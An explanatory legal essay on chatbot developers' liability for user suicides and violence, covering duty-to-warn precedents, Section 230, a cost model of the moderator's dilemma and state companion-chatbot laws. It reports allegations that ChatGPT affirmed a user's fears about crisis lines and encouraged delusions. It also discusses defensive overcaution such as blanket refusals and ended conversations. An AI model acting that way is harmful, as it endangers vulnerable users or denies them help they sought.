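*Tarasoff* concerns violence toward others, and in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) a California appeal court refused to extend it to suicide. A psychiatrist had concluded that a young woman was suicidal but had not told her parents, who sued after she died. The court decided that he had no duty to warn them, partly because confidentiality is so important in treatment. It did accept that a psychiatrist may have to take reasonable steps to protect a suicidal patient. The decision weakens the case of families who say that OpenAI should have called them,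 because even a psychiatrist who knew of the danger had no duty to warn the parents.

### A pastor and a university

In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the people who knew were pastors, not therapists. They had counseled Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of their Los Angeles church. After a suicide attempt in March 1979, he told two of the pastors that he was sorry he had survived. They didn't tell his doctors, and he killed himself a few weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

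The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty on counselors who were not therapists. The pastors did not have custody of Nally the way a hospital might, and their help was voluntary and noncommercial. Several doctors had also seen him after the attempt. The judges worried that liability would discourage people from offering this kind of help. The pastors knew more about Nally than anyone at OpenAI allegedly knew about Adam, but they had no duty to act on what they knew.

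*Nally* is probably OpenAI's best California precedent, but the comparison has weaknesses. ChatGPT is a commercial service, and Adam had paid a monthly fee for it since at least January 2025. Nally's parents and doctors knew about his attempt, while Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his. OpenAI can still fairly raise a similar concern about deterring people from confiding in ChatGPT.

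The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court went further in *Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018), after the suicide of a graduate student, Han Duy Nguyen. It held that a university has a limited duty if it actually knows that a student attempted suicide while enrolled or shortly before, or that the student has stated a plan or intention to do so. The university must then follow its suicide prevention protocol. If it has no protocol, it should arrange clinical care or, if the student refuses, notify their emergency contact.

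MIT won because Nguyen's earlier suicide attempts were more than a year before he enrolled and he had not told its staff of any plan to kill himself. The judges also said that employees who are not clinicians do not have to detect suicidal tendencies in a student who has not stated an intention to die by suicide.

A California court need not follow this decision, but it would be a natural one to adapt. Adam's alleged messages about his attempts would easily meet the *Nguyen* standard if an employee had read them. Unread scores probably would not, because the standard requires the university to have actual knowledge. Whether anyone opened the account could therefore decide the case, unlike under ordinary negligence. The required steps are also modest, and OpenAI already does something similar for adults who name a trusted contact.

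### Failing to help and making things worse

The families can argue that the company owed a duty of care even without a special relationship, because a person who creates a danger, or makes an existing one worse, owes ordinary care to the people it might hurt.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listeners to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control the teenagers. The California Supreme Court held that the station had a duty even without a special relationship, because its contest had created the risk.

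Most of the suicide lawsuits take this approach. Kristie Carrier, for example, complains that OpenAI failed to alert anyone about her daughter Alice, and also that ChatGPT agreed with Alice's fears about crisis lines. If a jury finds that this agreement made Alice less likely to seek help, OpenAI's position is much closer to the radio station's than to the silent bystander's.

Media companies have defeated similar claims. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court rejected the claim, partly because Osbourne had made the recordings years earlier and was not urging any particular listener to act. A chatbot differs on this point because it answers one person at a time, based on what that person has just said.

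Character.AI used the comparison with Osbourne when Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Judge Anne Conway nevertheless let the product liability and wrongful death claims proceed in May 2025. She was not prepared to rule that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The case could have set an important precedent, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

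A duty to act is much harder to establish than a duty not to do harm, and this affects how useful the flags are. ChatGPT's replies were acts, but leaving a flag unread was, on its own, an omission. OpenAI can argue that the flags belong to the weaker part of the case, the claim that it failed to act.

The families can reply that failing to rescue someone is hard to separate from acting carelessly. A driver who sees a pedestrian and doesn't brake has omitted something, but we would call that careless driving because the driver was already operating the car. OpenAI was likewise operating ChatGPT, which kept replying to Adam while OpenAI's systems allegedly scored his messages. On this view, the flags help show whether OpenAI met its existing duty to run its product carefully. This seems the better argument where ChatGPT's replies were harmful, but it is much weaker where they were harmless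 and the family's only complaint is that OpenAI didn't alert anyone.

The families can also argue that OpenAI voluntarily took on a duty. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking". Under this doctrine, someone who begins to protect another person without having to must do it with reasonable care. The plaintiff usually has to show that the attempt increased the danger or that somebody relied on it. Parents could hardly have relied on a classifier they had never heard of, but they might have relied on assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

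*Doe v. OpenAI*, filed on April 9, 2026, concerns stalking, not suicide, but it shows how a plaintiff can combine an allegation of knowledge with an alleged act by the company. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), OpenAI's automated system flagged the plaintiff's former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. An employee allegedly reviewed the account the next day, decided that the deactivation was a mistake, and restored it. About two months later, the plaintiff told OpenAI that he was stalking her. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no action.

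If she is right, an OpenAI employee saw the account, restored his access to the chatbot, and later learned the name of a likely victim. The Raines allege nothing comparable about their son's flags. Even so, the employee may have restored the account because they honestly thought the flag was a false alarm.

### Lior's case for a duty based on flags

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should develop a version of the *Tarasoff* duty for AI companies. It would apply when a company determines that a user poses a serious danger to others, or possibly to themselves. The company might then have to restrict the user's account, or alert the authorities or an emergency contact. Lior would keep the duty narrow. Conversations would be private by default, except for those that automated systems flag as dangerous.

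She thinks the duty could be easier to justify for a software company than for a therapist, because a therapist has to break a strong promise of confidentiality and a software company usually hasn't made one. The duty would also let courts decide cases under ordinary negligence, without first settling whether a chatbot is a product.

Lior herself notes that even trained therapists predict violence badly, and content moderators have less expertise. She adds that violent talk is so common online that false alarms would be frequent. A very broad duty might also encourage companies to watch their users closely and governments to misuse the resulting data.

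Her main suicide case is that of Jonathan Gavalas. She suggests that 38 flags in five weeks, along with what Google knew about earlier deaths linked to chatbots, could be enough to claim that Google had a duty to protect him. This argument relies heavily on flags, many of which may be false alarms. If so, a duty to warn someone after each flag would make companies send alarming messages about many people who were in no danger. A duty to have a person review the account after repeated flags, and to contact someone only if the reviewer found real danger, would be easier to defend.

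The argument from weak privacy is also open to the objection that users may care about privacy whether or not the law protects it. People tell ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts partly because they believe nobody is listening. A California court would have to explain why a chatbot company should warn a suicidal user's family when *Bellah* did not require a psychiatrist to warn a patient's.

### OpenAI's answer in the Tumbler Ridge cases

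Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, may have to rule on part of this debate. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that by November 2026 she was handling 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, brought by victims' relatives, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia. The plaintiffs say OpenAI should have alerted the police after its system flagged Van Rootselaar's account. Two employees who reviewed the account allegedly thought the threat was credible.

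On October 29, Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, argued that OpenAI owed the same duty to protect third parties that therapists do. On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss all the cases. They replied that neither they nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) likewise describes OpenAI as rejecting the standard for therapists. OpenAI also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product.

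OpenAI is right that it has no license, which is a good answer to a claim under the 1985 statute because that statute is about psychotherapists. It is a less complete answer to *Tarasoff*, where the court based the duty on a special relationship. California courts have since recognized such relationships in other settings. In 2018, the state's Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. But *Nally* shows that a counseling relationship without a therapist may not be enough, and Van Rootselaar's victims had no relationship with OpenAI.

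OpenAI also said that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This matters because therapists in California have to protect only victims they can reasonably identify. The objection that the victim could not be identified would not work in a suicide case, since the person in danger is the account holder. In that respect, a flag-based duty would be easier to apply in Adam's case than in Van Rootselaar's, even though California's precedents on warnings are less favorable in suicide cases.

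Corley had not ruled on the duty by December 5. On December 3, she ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She said a central issue was "ChatGPT's responses" to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. That phrase may suggest that she is at least as interested in what ChatGPT wrote as in OpenAI's failure to call the police, though a ruling about sealing documents is weak evidence of that.

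The judge may never decide whether a flag can create a duty, because OpenAI wants the cases moved to British Columbia. She is due to hear that request on December 17. If she grants it, the families in the California suicide cases will have to wait for another judge to decide the question.

### Suicide as the user's own act

Even if OpenAI knew about Adam and had a duty to protect him, the Raines must prove that its conduct was a substantial factor in his death. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against chatbot companies to depend largely on causation.

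Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act, a free choice that broke the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court described two exceptions. A defendant could be liable if the carelessness produced an impulse the person could not control, or if the defendant had meant to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

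The traditional rule makes little sense when suicide is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. A hospital that carelessly leaves a suicidal patient alone can't escape liability by saying the patient chose to die. Knowledge therefore matters to causation too. The more clearly OpenAI knew that Adam was suicidal, the harder it would be to call his suicide an unforeseeable act of his own. But OpenAI could still argue that it doesn't take charge of its users the way a hospital takes charge of its patients.

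The answer may also differ between two deaths linked to the same conversations. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, before he killed himself. In the ruling quoted by Legal Newsline, Seeborg wrote that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused his suicide.

### Whether acting on the flag would have changed the outcome

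A jury can look at ChatGPT's replies to consider whether they pushed Adam toward suicide, but if the Raines say that OpenAI should have acted on the flags, the jury has to imagine what would have happened if it had.

Under *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a California cancer case that Ayanian cites, a family cannot win damages for a death after a late diagnosis if the patient would probably have died even with prompt treatment. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that alerting parents would save four in ten teenagers in a situation like Adam's. A company that sent no alerts would let many teenagers die who could have lived, but a family with only that statistic could not prove that an alert would probably have saved its own child. The family would need evidence about that particular child.

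The answer depends largely on which step the company left out. Another helpline message would probably have made little difference to Adam, if OpenAI is right that ChatGPT had already directed him to help more than 100 times. The argument that an alert to his parents would have made a difference is more promising, because they can testify about what they would have done. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reply that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including "trusted persons in his life", in the days and weeks before he died.

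OpenAI could use this to argue that people close to Adam already had a warning and that another would not have saved him. But a teenager can reach out without saying that he has attempted suicide, and a parent can easily miss a hint. A message from OpenAI telling Adam's parents that he might be in immediate danger would have been much harder to overlook. The Raines' argument seems fairly strong, though a jury would need to know exactly what Adam had told people.

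The date of the warning matters too. Mathias Habib allegedly asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life on March 30, 2026, and died 23 days later. His mother can argue that she could have used that time to help him if someone had told her. Kristie Carrier would have had much less time if the first flags serious enough for a reviewer had come in the last two days of her daughter's life.

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account eight months before the shooting. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province says a report to the police could have prevented the shooting. But many other things could have contributed to it during those eight months. Even if OpenAI had reported her, the police might have visited her and found no grounds to act. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*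 (2026), OpenAI argues that much of the evidence about causation is in British Columbia, with the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who might have changed the outcome.

### California's law against blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law passed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, when sued over harm from that system, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, after Adam's death, so lawyers may disagree about whether it applies to his case.

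AB 316 still lets a company dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault. It therefore does little to weaken OpenAI's answer to the Raines, in which the company blames Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and his earlier illness. The law would help the families more if OpenAI argued that nobody at the company chose the words ChatGPT sent him. But making OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT wrote doesn't establish that OpenAI knew what ChatGPT or a classifier had detected, so the families would still have to prove knowledge for the claims that require it.

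## Could a developer lower its liability by not looking for suicide risk?

If OpenAI had never built a moderation classifier, the Raines would have had no flags to count in their complaint. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a chatbot company faces less legal risk without one. When finding a problem creates more liability than never looking, companies have an incentive not to monitor, which is called the moderator's dilemma. Online services first faced it in the 1990s, in two libel cases with opposite results.

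### CompuServe and Prodigy

Under American libel law, a newspaper is responsible for a libel it prints even if somebody else said it first. A bookseller is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know that something it sold contained a libel. Judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a newspaper or a bookseller.

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc* (1991), heard in the Southern District of New York, CompuServe ran a kind of electronic library that carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism. The publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The owners of a service that competed with Rumorville sued over several statements, including one that called their product a "new start-up scam". CompuServe argued that it had not known about the statements and had no reason to, and it won. Brannon and Holmes (2024),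 in *Section 230*, explain that the judge found CompuServe similar enough to a newsstand to be treated like one.

In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a brokerage firm sued Prodigy over a bulletin board post that called one of the firm's stock offerings "100% criminal fraud". Prodigy advertised itself as a service for families. Its software scanned every post for offensive language, and "Board Leaders" could delete posts that broke its guidelines. Prodigy said it could not manually review 60,000 messages a day. The New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, still treated it as a publisher because it had made a "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control".

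CompuServe was therefore better off for not looking. The digital rights group EFF writes that Prodigy could have avoided liability only by giving up moderation and becoming a "blind host".

The judge had anticipated this objection and replied that it wrongly assumed customers would not pay a service for the extra control and the legal risk that came with it, and that Prodigy presumably moderated its boards because families wanted it to. Parents might likewise prefer a chatbot that watches for signs of suicide risk. But they can't see whether a company runs a good classifier or only advertises one, so companies may gain more from advertising a classifier than from running a good one.

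The judge held Prodigy responsible because it controlled its boards, and he did not have to find that anyone there knew about the posts. The families suing OpenAI make a slightly different argument, that its monitoring gave it knowledge. This is closer to a problem that came up two years after the Prodigy ruling.

### Section 230 and liability after notice

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Act in response to the Prodigy decision, which Cox called "backward". Under the law, an online service may not be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. A separate provision protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. The U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* lists removing "disincentives" to blocking and filtering technology among the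 law's aims.

Congress passed Section 230 less than nine months after the Prodigy decision. Online services had little time to show whether they would stop moderating, so the history is better evidence of what lawmakers feared than of how companies behave.

The Fourth Circuit's *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) extended the protection to services that had received a warning. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but similar advertisements kept appearing, and by April 30 he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He argued that AOL was responsible once it knew, like a bookseller who has been told about a libel.

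The judges ruled that Section 230 barred this claim too. They reasoned that if a service became liable once it had notice of a post, it would have to investigate every complaint quickly. Since it could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would tend to remove whatever anyone complained about. If it screened posts, it would have notice more often, which would create "a stronger basis for liability", so it would probably stop screening.

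This is the closest parallel to self-harm flags, because each flag works like a notice that the company sends to itself. The equivalents of the two reactions the judges predicted would be a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide with anyone and a developer that switches off its classifier. But the judges had no evidence that any service had reacted in either way. Their ruling also left Zeran with no claim against AOL, even though he had given it about as clear a warning as anyone could.

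### Why Section 230 may not cover a chatbot

Section 230 protects a service from claims about information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as a provider of it, and a chatbot's developer seems to be at least partly responsible for the chatbot's replies. Cox has said that Section 230 will not be a defense when ChatGPT creates the content, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court argument.

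Whether Section 230 protects generative AI isn't settled. A user's prompts help shape the reply, and the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts could treat the user and the model as co-creators. The advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks Section 230 does not shield generative AI but acknowledges that others disagree. Character.AI's behavior may be a better guide than these opinions. A source quoted by Fortune (2025) noted that the company had tried several defenses in a lawsuit over its chatbot but had not claimed Section 230 protection.

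A complaint that OpenAI ignored Adam Raine's messages is a little different, since he wrote them. But his parents object that OpenAI failed to protect him, not that it published the messages, so Section 230 probably fits that complaint poorly too.

A developer can still win without Section 230 immunity. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* points out that the plaintiff must still prove the underlying claim. The developer mainly loses the chance to end the lawsuit early, before spending much on lawyers or handing over its records.

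### The incentive in numbers

Suppose that 100 users of a chatbot come to serious harm each year, and that a good detection system would prevent 40 of these harms. On average, a harm costs the company $10 million in damages and legal fees if it knew about the risk and $2 million if it didn't. (All of these figures are invented.)

If the company looks for suicide risk, 60 harms remain. At $10 million each they cost $600 million, and a detector that costs $50 million a year brings the total to $650 million. If the company doesn't look, 100 harms at $2 million each cost $200 million. It saves $450 million by not looking, and 40 more people are harmed.

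Suppose courts also make the company pay $10 million for each harm it should have known about, and they think any reasonable company would have looked. Not looking then costs $1,000 million, while looking still costs $650 million, so the company now has a financial incentive to look.

In general, looking is cheaper for the company if:

(1 − a) × H × K + D < H × U

Here H is the number of harms that would occur without detection, a is the share of them that detection prevents, K is the average cost of a harm the company knew about, U is the average cost of one it didn't know about, and D is the cost of the detector.

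With these numbers, looking is cheaper only if U is above $6.5 million. Courts could raise U that far without catching every company that avoids looking. The average would exceed $6.5 million if they charged $10 million in more than 56.25% of the cases where the company hadn't looked and $2 million in the rest. A better detector would also help, but if U stayed at $2 million, the detector would have to prevent more than 85% of the harms to make looking cheaper.

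The least realistic assumption is that all 60 remaining harms cost $10 million each. The classifier would miss some of them, and a court might not treat an unread flag as knowledge. If the company counted as knowing about only 30 of the 60, looking would cost $410 million, which is still more than twice the cost of not looking.

The calculation also leaves out what the company did after it found a risk. A company that detects a crisis and responds reasonably has a good defense to a negligence claim, even if the person dies. If the company responded reasonably in all 60 cases and each cost only $2 million, looking would cost $170 million, compared with $200 million for not looking. Knowing about a risk is expensive mainly for a company that doesn't act on it, or that expects juries to find any response inadequate after a death.

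### What the calculation leaves out

A company has reasons to look for suicide risk besides avoiding damages. Parents may stop paying for a chatbot that they associate with suicides. Employees may refuse to work on a product that ignores people in crisis, and executives may not want users to die. The calculation includes the 40 people spared only as lawsuits avoided and omits the great value of their lives to themselves and their families.

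State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Regulation can encourage developers to look for suicide risk by requiring detection, or discourage them by attaching duties to each detection. Under one bill analyzed by the California Assembly, a chatbot that detected a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours would have to stop replying until a human moderator reviewed it. A company with a less sensitive detector would have fewer of these pauses.

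### The case for a liability shield

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* (April 2026), Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, say they think the incentive is real and that lawmakers are making it worse. They start from the fact that nobody can prevent every suicide. If a company can be liable for any conversation later linked to a death, they expect it to choose the response that is easiest to defend, such as pushing the 988 crisis line even when nobody has mentioned suicide, or ending the conversation.

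Miers and Yeh argue that both responses can hurt people. Someone referred to a crisis line they already know about may feel dismissed, and someone who has just confided in a chatbot may feel beyond help when it stops answering. Many people choose a chatbot because they fear a person would judge them or call the police. Miers and Yeh also say liability discourages companies from investing in better detection, because any improvement could create legal risk when some users inevitably harm themselves.

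Their evidence that people would lose something valuable is mostly self-reported. In a study of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had helped them avoid suicide. In a survey of people aged 12 to 21, 13% had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and more than 92% of those said it was helpful. These figures are a good reason not to ban such conversations, but they don't show how a company would respond to a lawsuit.

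Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a liability shield "akin to" Section 230 so that companies can keep improving their systems, but they don't say exactly what the shield would cover. They also like a Pennsylvania proposal to fund AI models that identify suicide risk among veterans.

Mike Masnick defended the idea in May in *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*, published on Techdirt, the technology blog he runs. He compares chatbot companies to Prodigy, which took on more liability because it tried to moderate. He thinks that the best system would probably have AI identify the risk and trained people step in, but that a company building one today would create evidence for future lawsuits. He adds that in the last weeks or month of their lives, roughly half of those who kill themselves tell a doctor that they have no intention of doing so, which makes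 it hard to say which conversation caused a death.

He accepts that the Replika study is a few years old and relies on self-reports. He also says a shield would be compatible with rules against chatbots that pose as licensed therapists.

A chatbot can't offer a crisis line at every hint of distress unless something detects the hint. Fear of lawsuits might therefore lead developers to rely more on crude detection, with a low threshold and an automatic response, and less on careful detection that can tell a bad day from an emergency. That would be a bad result, but developers would still be looking for suicide risk.

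The comparison with social media is also weaker than it seems. Miers and Yeh say that large platforms reacted to regulatory pressure by hiding or banning discussions of suicide, and Masnick repeats the point. But those platforms already had Section 230 protection. If they restricted these discussions anyway, similar protection might not stop chatbot companies from doing the same.

### Replies to the shield

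Lawmakers may not need to create a liability shield if courts refuse to reduce a company's liability because it didn't look for suicide risk. Lior accepts that a very broad duty to protect users could tempt companies to stop monitoring, but she expects courts to reject willful blindness when there is clear evidence of ongoing serious harm. The strict test for willful blindness might not cover a developer that never built a detector. Ordinary negligence is the stronger argument in that case, because a jury can still find that a reasonable company would have built one.

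Not looking for suicide risk also does little to defeat a claim about the product's design. The Raines contend that their son's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", in a passage quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. If a company switches off its classifier, its chatbot still writes every reply, and plaintiffs could allege that the lack of a detector is part of the defect.

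If families in the invented example could win an average of $7 million without proving knowledge, those claims alone would make it cheaper for the developer to look. The dilemma therefore depends partly on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. If OpenAI persuades the California courts that it doesn't, design claims will be harder to win, U will fall, and companies will have more to gain from not knowing.

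The most serious problem with a shield is that it could remove a company's reason to act on what it finds. Under *Zeran*, AOL had no legal reason to respond to a man who was receiving death threats. With complete immunity, the company in the example would pay nothing for any harm, so the law would neither punish nor encourage detection. The detector would be the company's only expense, and not looking would still save it $50 million.

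A narrower shield could avoid this by covering only companies that look for risk and respond reasonably to what they find. The table compares the options using the same invented figures, assuming that a company that looks also responds reasonably.

| Legal rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million per harm if the company knew, $2 million if it didn't | $650 million | $200 million |
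| $10 million if the company knew or should have known | $650 million | $1,000 million |
| $10 million only if the company knew and responded unreasonably, otherwise $2 million | $170 million | $200 million |
| Complete immunity | $50 million | $0 |
| Immunity only for companies that look and respond reasonably, otherwise $2 million | $50 million | $200 million |

Section 230 offers a small precedent for a condition like this, since its protection for removing material applies only to actions taken in good faith. But deciding whether a company's response was reasonable may require the same discovery and expert testimony as a negligence trial. Companies value Section 230 mainly because judges can often dismiss a case before any of that begins, and a demanding condition would take away much of this benefit. If the condition were easy to meet, it might protect a company that only displays a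 helpline number.

Miers and Yeh could reply that even a company with a good defense may settle to avoid the expense of a trial, and that a small developer might be unable to afford a settlement or a trial. This is a fair argument for clear rules about what counts as a reasonable response, but a weaker one for protecting a company that ignored a flag its own reviewers had read.

### What developers have done so far

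The most visible changes since families began suing chatbot companies have been toward more detection, although the simple prediction was that companies would cut back. OpenAI began alerting some parents about a month after the Raines sued, and it later added alerts to trusted contacts. Both features use human reviewers, who give the company the clearest kind of knowledge that a user may be at risk.

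Miers discussed these changes on May 18, 2026, in Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*. She writes that new legislation doesn't seem to have stopped Google and OpenAI from improving their models, and that mainstream chatbots have become notably better at recognizing suicidal intent. Because she supports a shield, this concession is fairly good evidence of the companies' recent behavior. She still expects that growing litigation could persuade companies to avoid the subject, and she doubts that OpenAI's trusted contacts will protect it from liability if a user is harmed anyway.

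It doesn't refute the moderator's dilemma, however. A company that has just been sued over a suicide can hardly say afterward that it had no reason to look, so a lawsuit increases the legal risk of not knowing as well as the risk of knowing. OpenAI may have added detection because it expected juries to ask what it should have known, as the second version of the calculation predicts. But it was also facing bad publicity and new laws, and its employees may have wanted to prevent more deaths. We can't tell from the timing which of these reasons led OpenAI to add detection.

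The new features also don't show what companies would have done without the lawsuits. They might have built the same safeguards more slowly, or better ones if their lawyers had worried less. Companies announce the safeguards they add but rarely the ones they decide against.

Some evidence fits Miers and Yeh's prediction. Character.AI decided to end open-ended conversations for users under 18, which is close to the withdrawal they describe. The decision may have been sensible, since the company had no proven way to make those conversations safe, but it also took them away from teenagers who found them helpful.

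Small companies may be more likely to withdraw. Miers describes Nomi, a companion chatbot that tries to stay in character even when a user is in crisis. Its chief executive thinks users are more likely to accept help from a character they trust, and says the chatbot still refers them to crisis resources when necessary. Miers argues that laws like California's now require a chatbot to break character, so companies like Nomi will have to change their approach or leave the market. OpenAI can afford review teams and lawyers, so its behavior may be a poor guide to what a company with 20 employees would do.

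### What a hidden retreat would look like

A company that wanted to know less about suicide risk among its users could make less noticeable changes than switching off its classifier, and the product would look as safe as before. It would probably not switch the classifier off, because a jury would find that hard to forgive.

A developer could try to lower its liability by keeping fewer records. Suppose the message "I don't think I want to be here any more" gets a high score and triggers a helpline message, and the company then deletes the score. The company has no record of the flag for a lawyer to obtain, but it also can't see that the same person was flagged 20 times that week. Deleting scores also protects users' privacy, so a short retention period proves little by itself. It would look more suspicious if the company deleted self-harm scores within a day but kept scores for violence or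 spam for a year, since the privacy argument applies to all of them.

A company could also choose not to estimate how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI's published estimate was useful to researchers, but it will also be useful to plaintiffs whose relatives died after it came out. A competitor's lawyers might advise against doing a similar study, and nobody outside the company would notice that it was missing.

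Blanket refusals are easier to detect. A researcher could send a chatbot the same few hundred harmless messages every month, including questions written as if from a novelist, a nursing student and a woman whose brother had killed himself. If the chatbot suddenly refused most of them or answered with only a crisis number, the company had probably become more defensive. The date of the change could suggest whether a lawsuit or a new law had prompted it, though an honest attempt to fix a dangerous failure might look the same at first.

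A subtler sign would be a chatbot that avoids asking users about suicidal thoughts. If it asks directly, a user who has only hinted at them may say so explicitly, and the company would find that hard to explain away. In simulated conversations tested by Spring Health's researchers, chatbots often failed to ask. This probably reflects their training more than any legal strategy, since a model trained to be agreeable may avoid awkward questions. But a company worried about what it might learn would have little reason to correct this.

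Outsiders can test a chatbot's replies, but not the developer's flagging thresholds, its deletion schedule or the studies it decided not to run. Plaintiffs can ask for those records in discovery, and former employees may describe them. The best evidence that a developer cut back on detecting suicide risk to reduce its liability would be a memo in which its lawyer recommended keeping fewer scores for that reason, but attorney-client privilege would usually protect the memo from disclosure.

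## Which legal rules reward looking for risk, and which discourage it?

A developer that cut back on detecting suicide risk to lower its liability could now be breaking the law in several states, because statutes have required chatbot companies to look for this risk since late 2025. Other laws, mostly written for hospitals, websites and medical devices, affect the same choice less directly.

### Laws that require detection

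New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025. The law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), bans "AI companions" that lack a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm. When the system detects them, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. According to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A full year at the maximum would total about $5.5 million, which could ruin a small company but would hardly affect Google.

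Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has barred companion chatbots from talking to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney's fees.

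Under New York's law, a company with a decent classifier has probably complied even if the classifier misses a message, because the company made reasonable efforts. Under California's SB 243, the referral depends on what the user expresses, not on what the company detects. A family could argue that each missed message was a violation, though the company would reply that it only had to maintain a protocol. If the family is right, SB 243 gives companies more reason to look for risk, because failing to notice it would be no excuse.

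Neither law requires a person to read anything, and more hotline referrals alone might have changed little for Adam Raine.

From July 2027, California operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made, and the office will publish the data. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required them to report how often they detected suicidal ideation. The final version's count excludes flags that lead to no referral.

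The count could also mislead the public. Suppose two chatbots each receive 100,000 suicidal messages a year, and the first detects 80% of them while the second detects 20%. If each detection leads to a referral, the first company reports 80,000 referrals and the second reports 20,000. A reader might conclude that the second chatbot has fewer suicidal users. A company that worries about headlines would have a small reason to look less carefully.

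SB 243 also leaves a company's other legal duties in place, so a company that complies can still face a negligence lawsuit. The law increases a company's legal exposure for failing to look for risk, without reducing the exposure that comes from knowing about it.

By September 2026, 12 states had passed companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Hawaii's was already in force, and nine more take effect in 2027. Washington's law covers eating disorders as well as suicide, requires companies to publish their referral counts and lets individuals sue (Mondaq, *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*). Oregon's allows damages of $1,000 per violation (Mondaq, *Pacific Northwest Leads On AI Companion Regulation*).

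In July 2026, *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (KESQ, 2026) counted three proposals in Congress, which had not yet passed a comprehensive chatbot law. One bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for minors. As introduced in October 2025, it would also punish companies that offer a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide. The recklessness standard could cover a company that suspects a problem and decides not to check.

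Chatlani reports in *AI therapy chatbots draw new oversight as suicides raise alarm* that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 meant to override state AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and states have kept passing AI laws.

### Whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot

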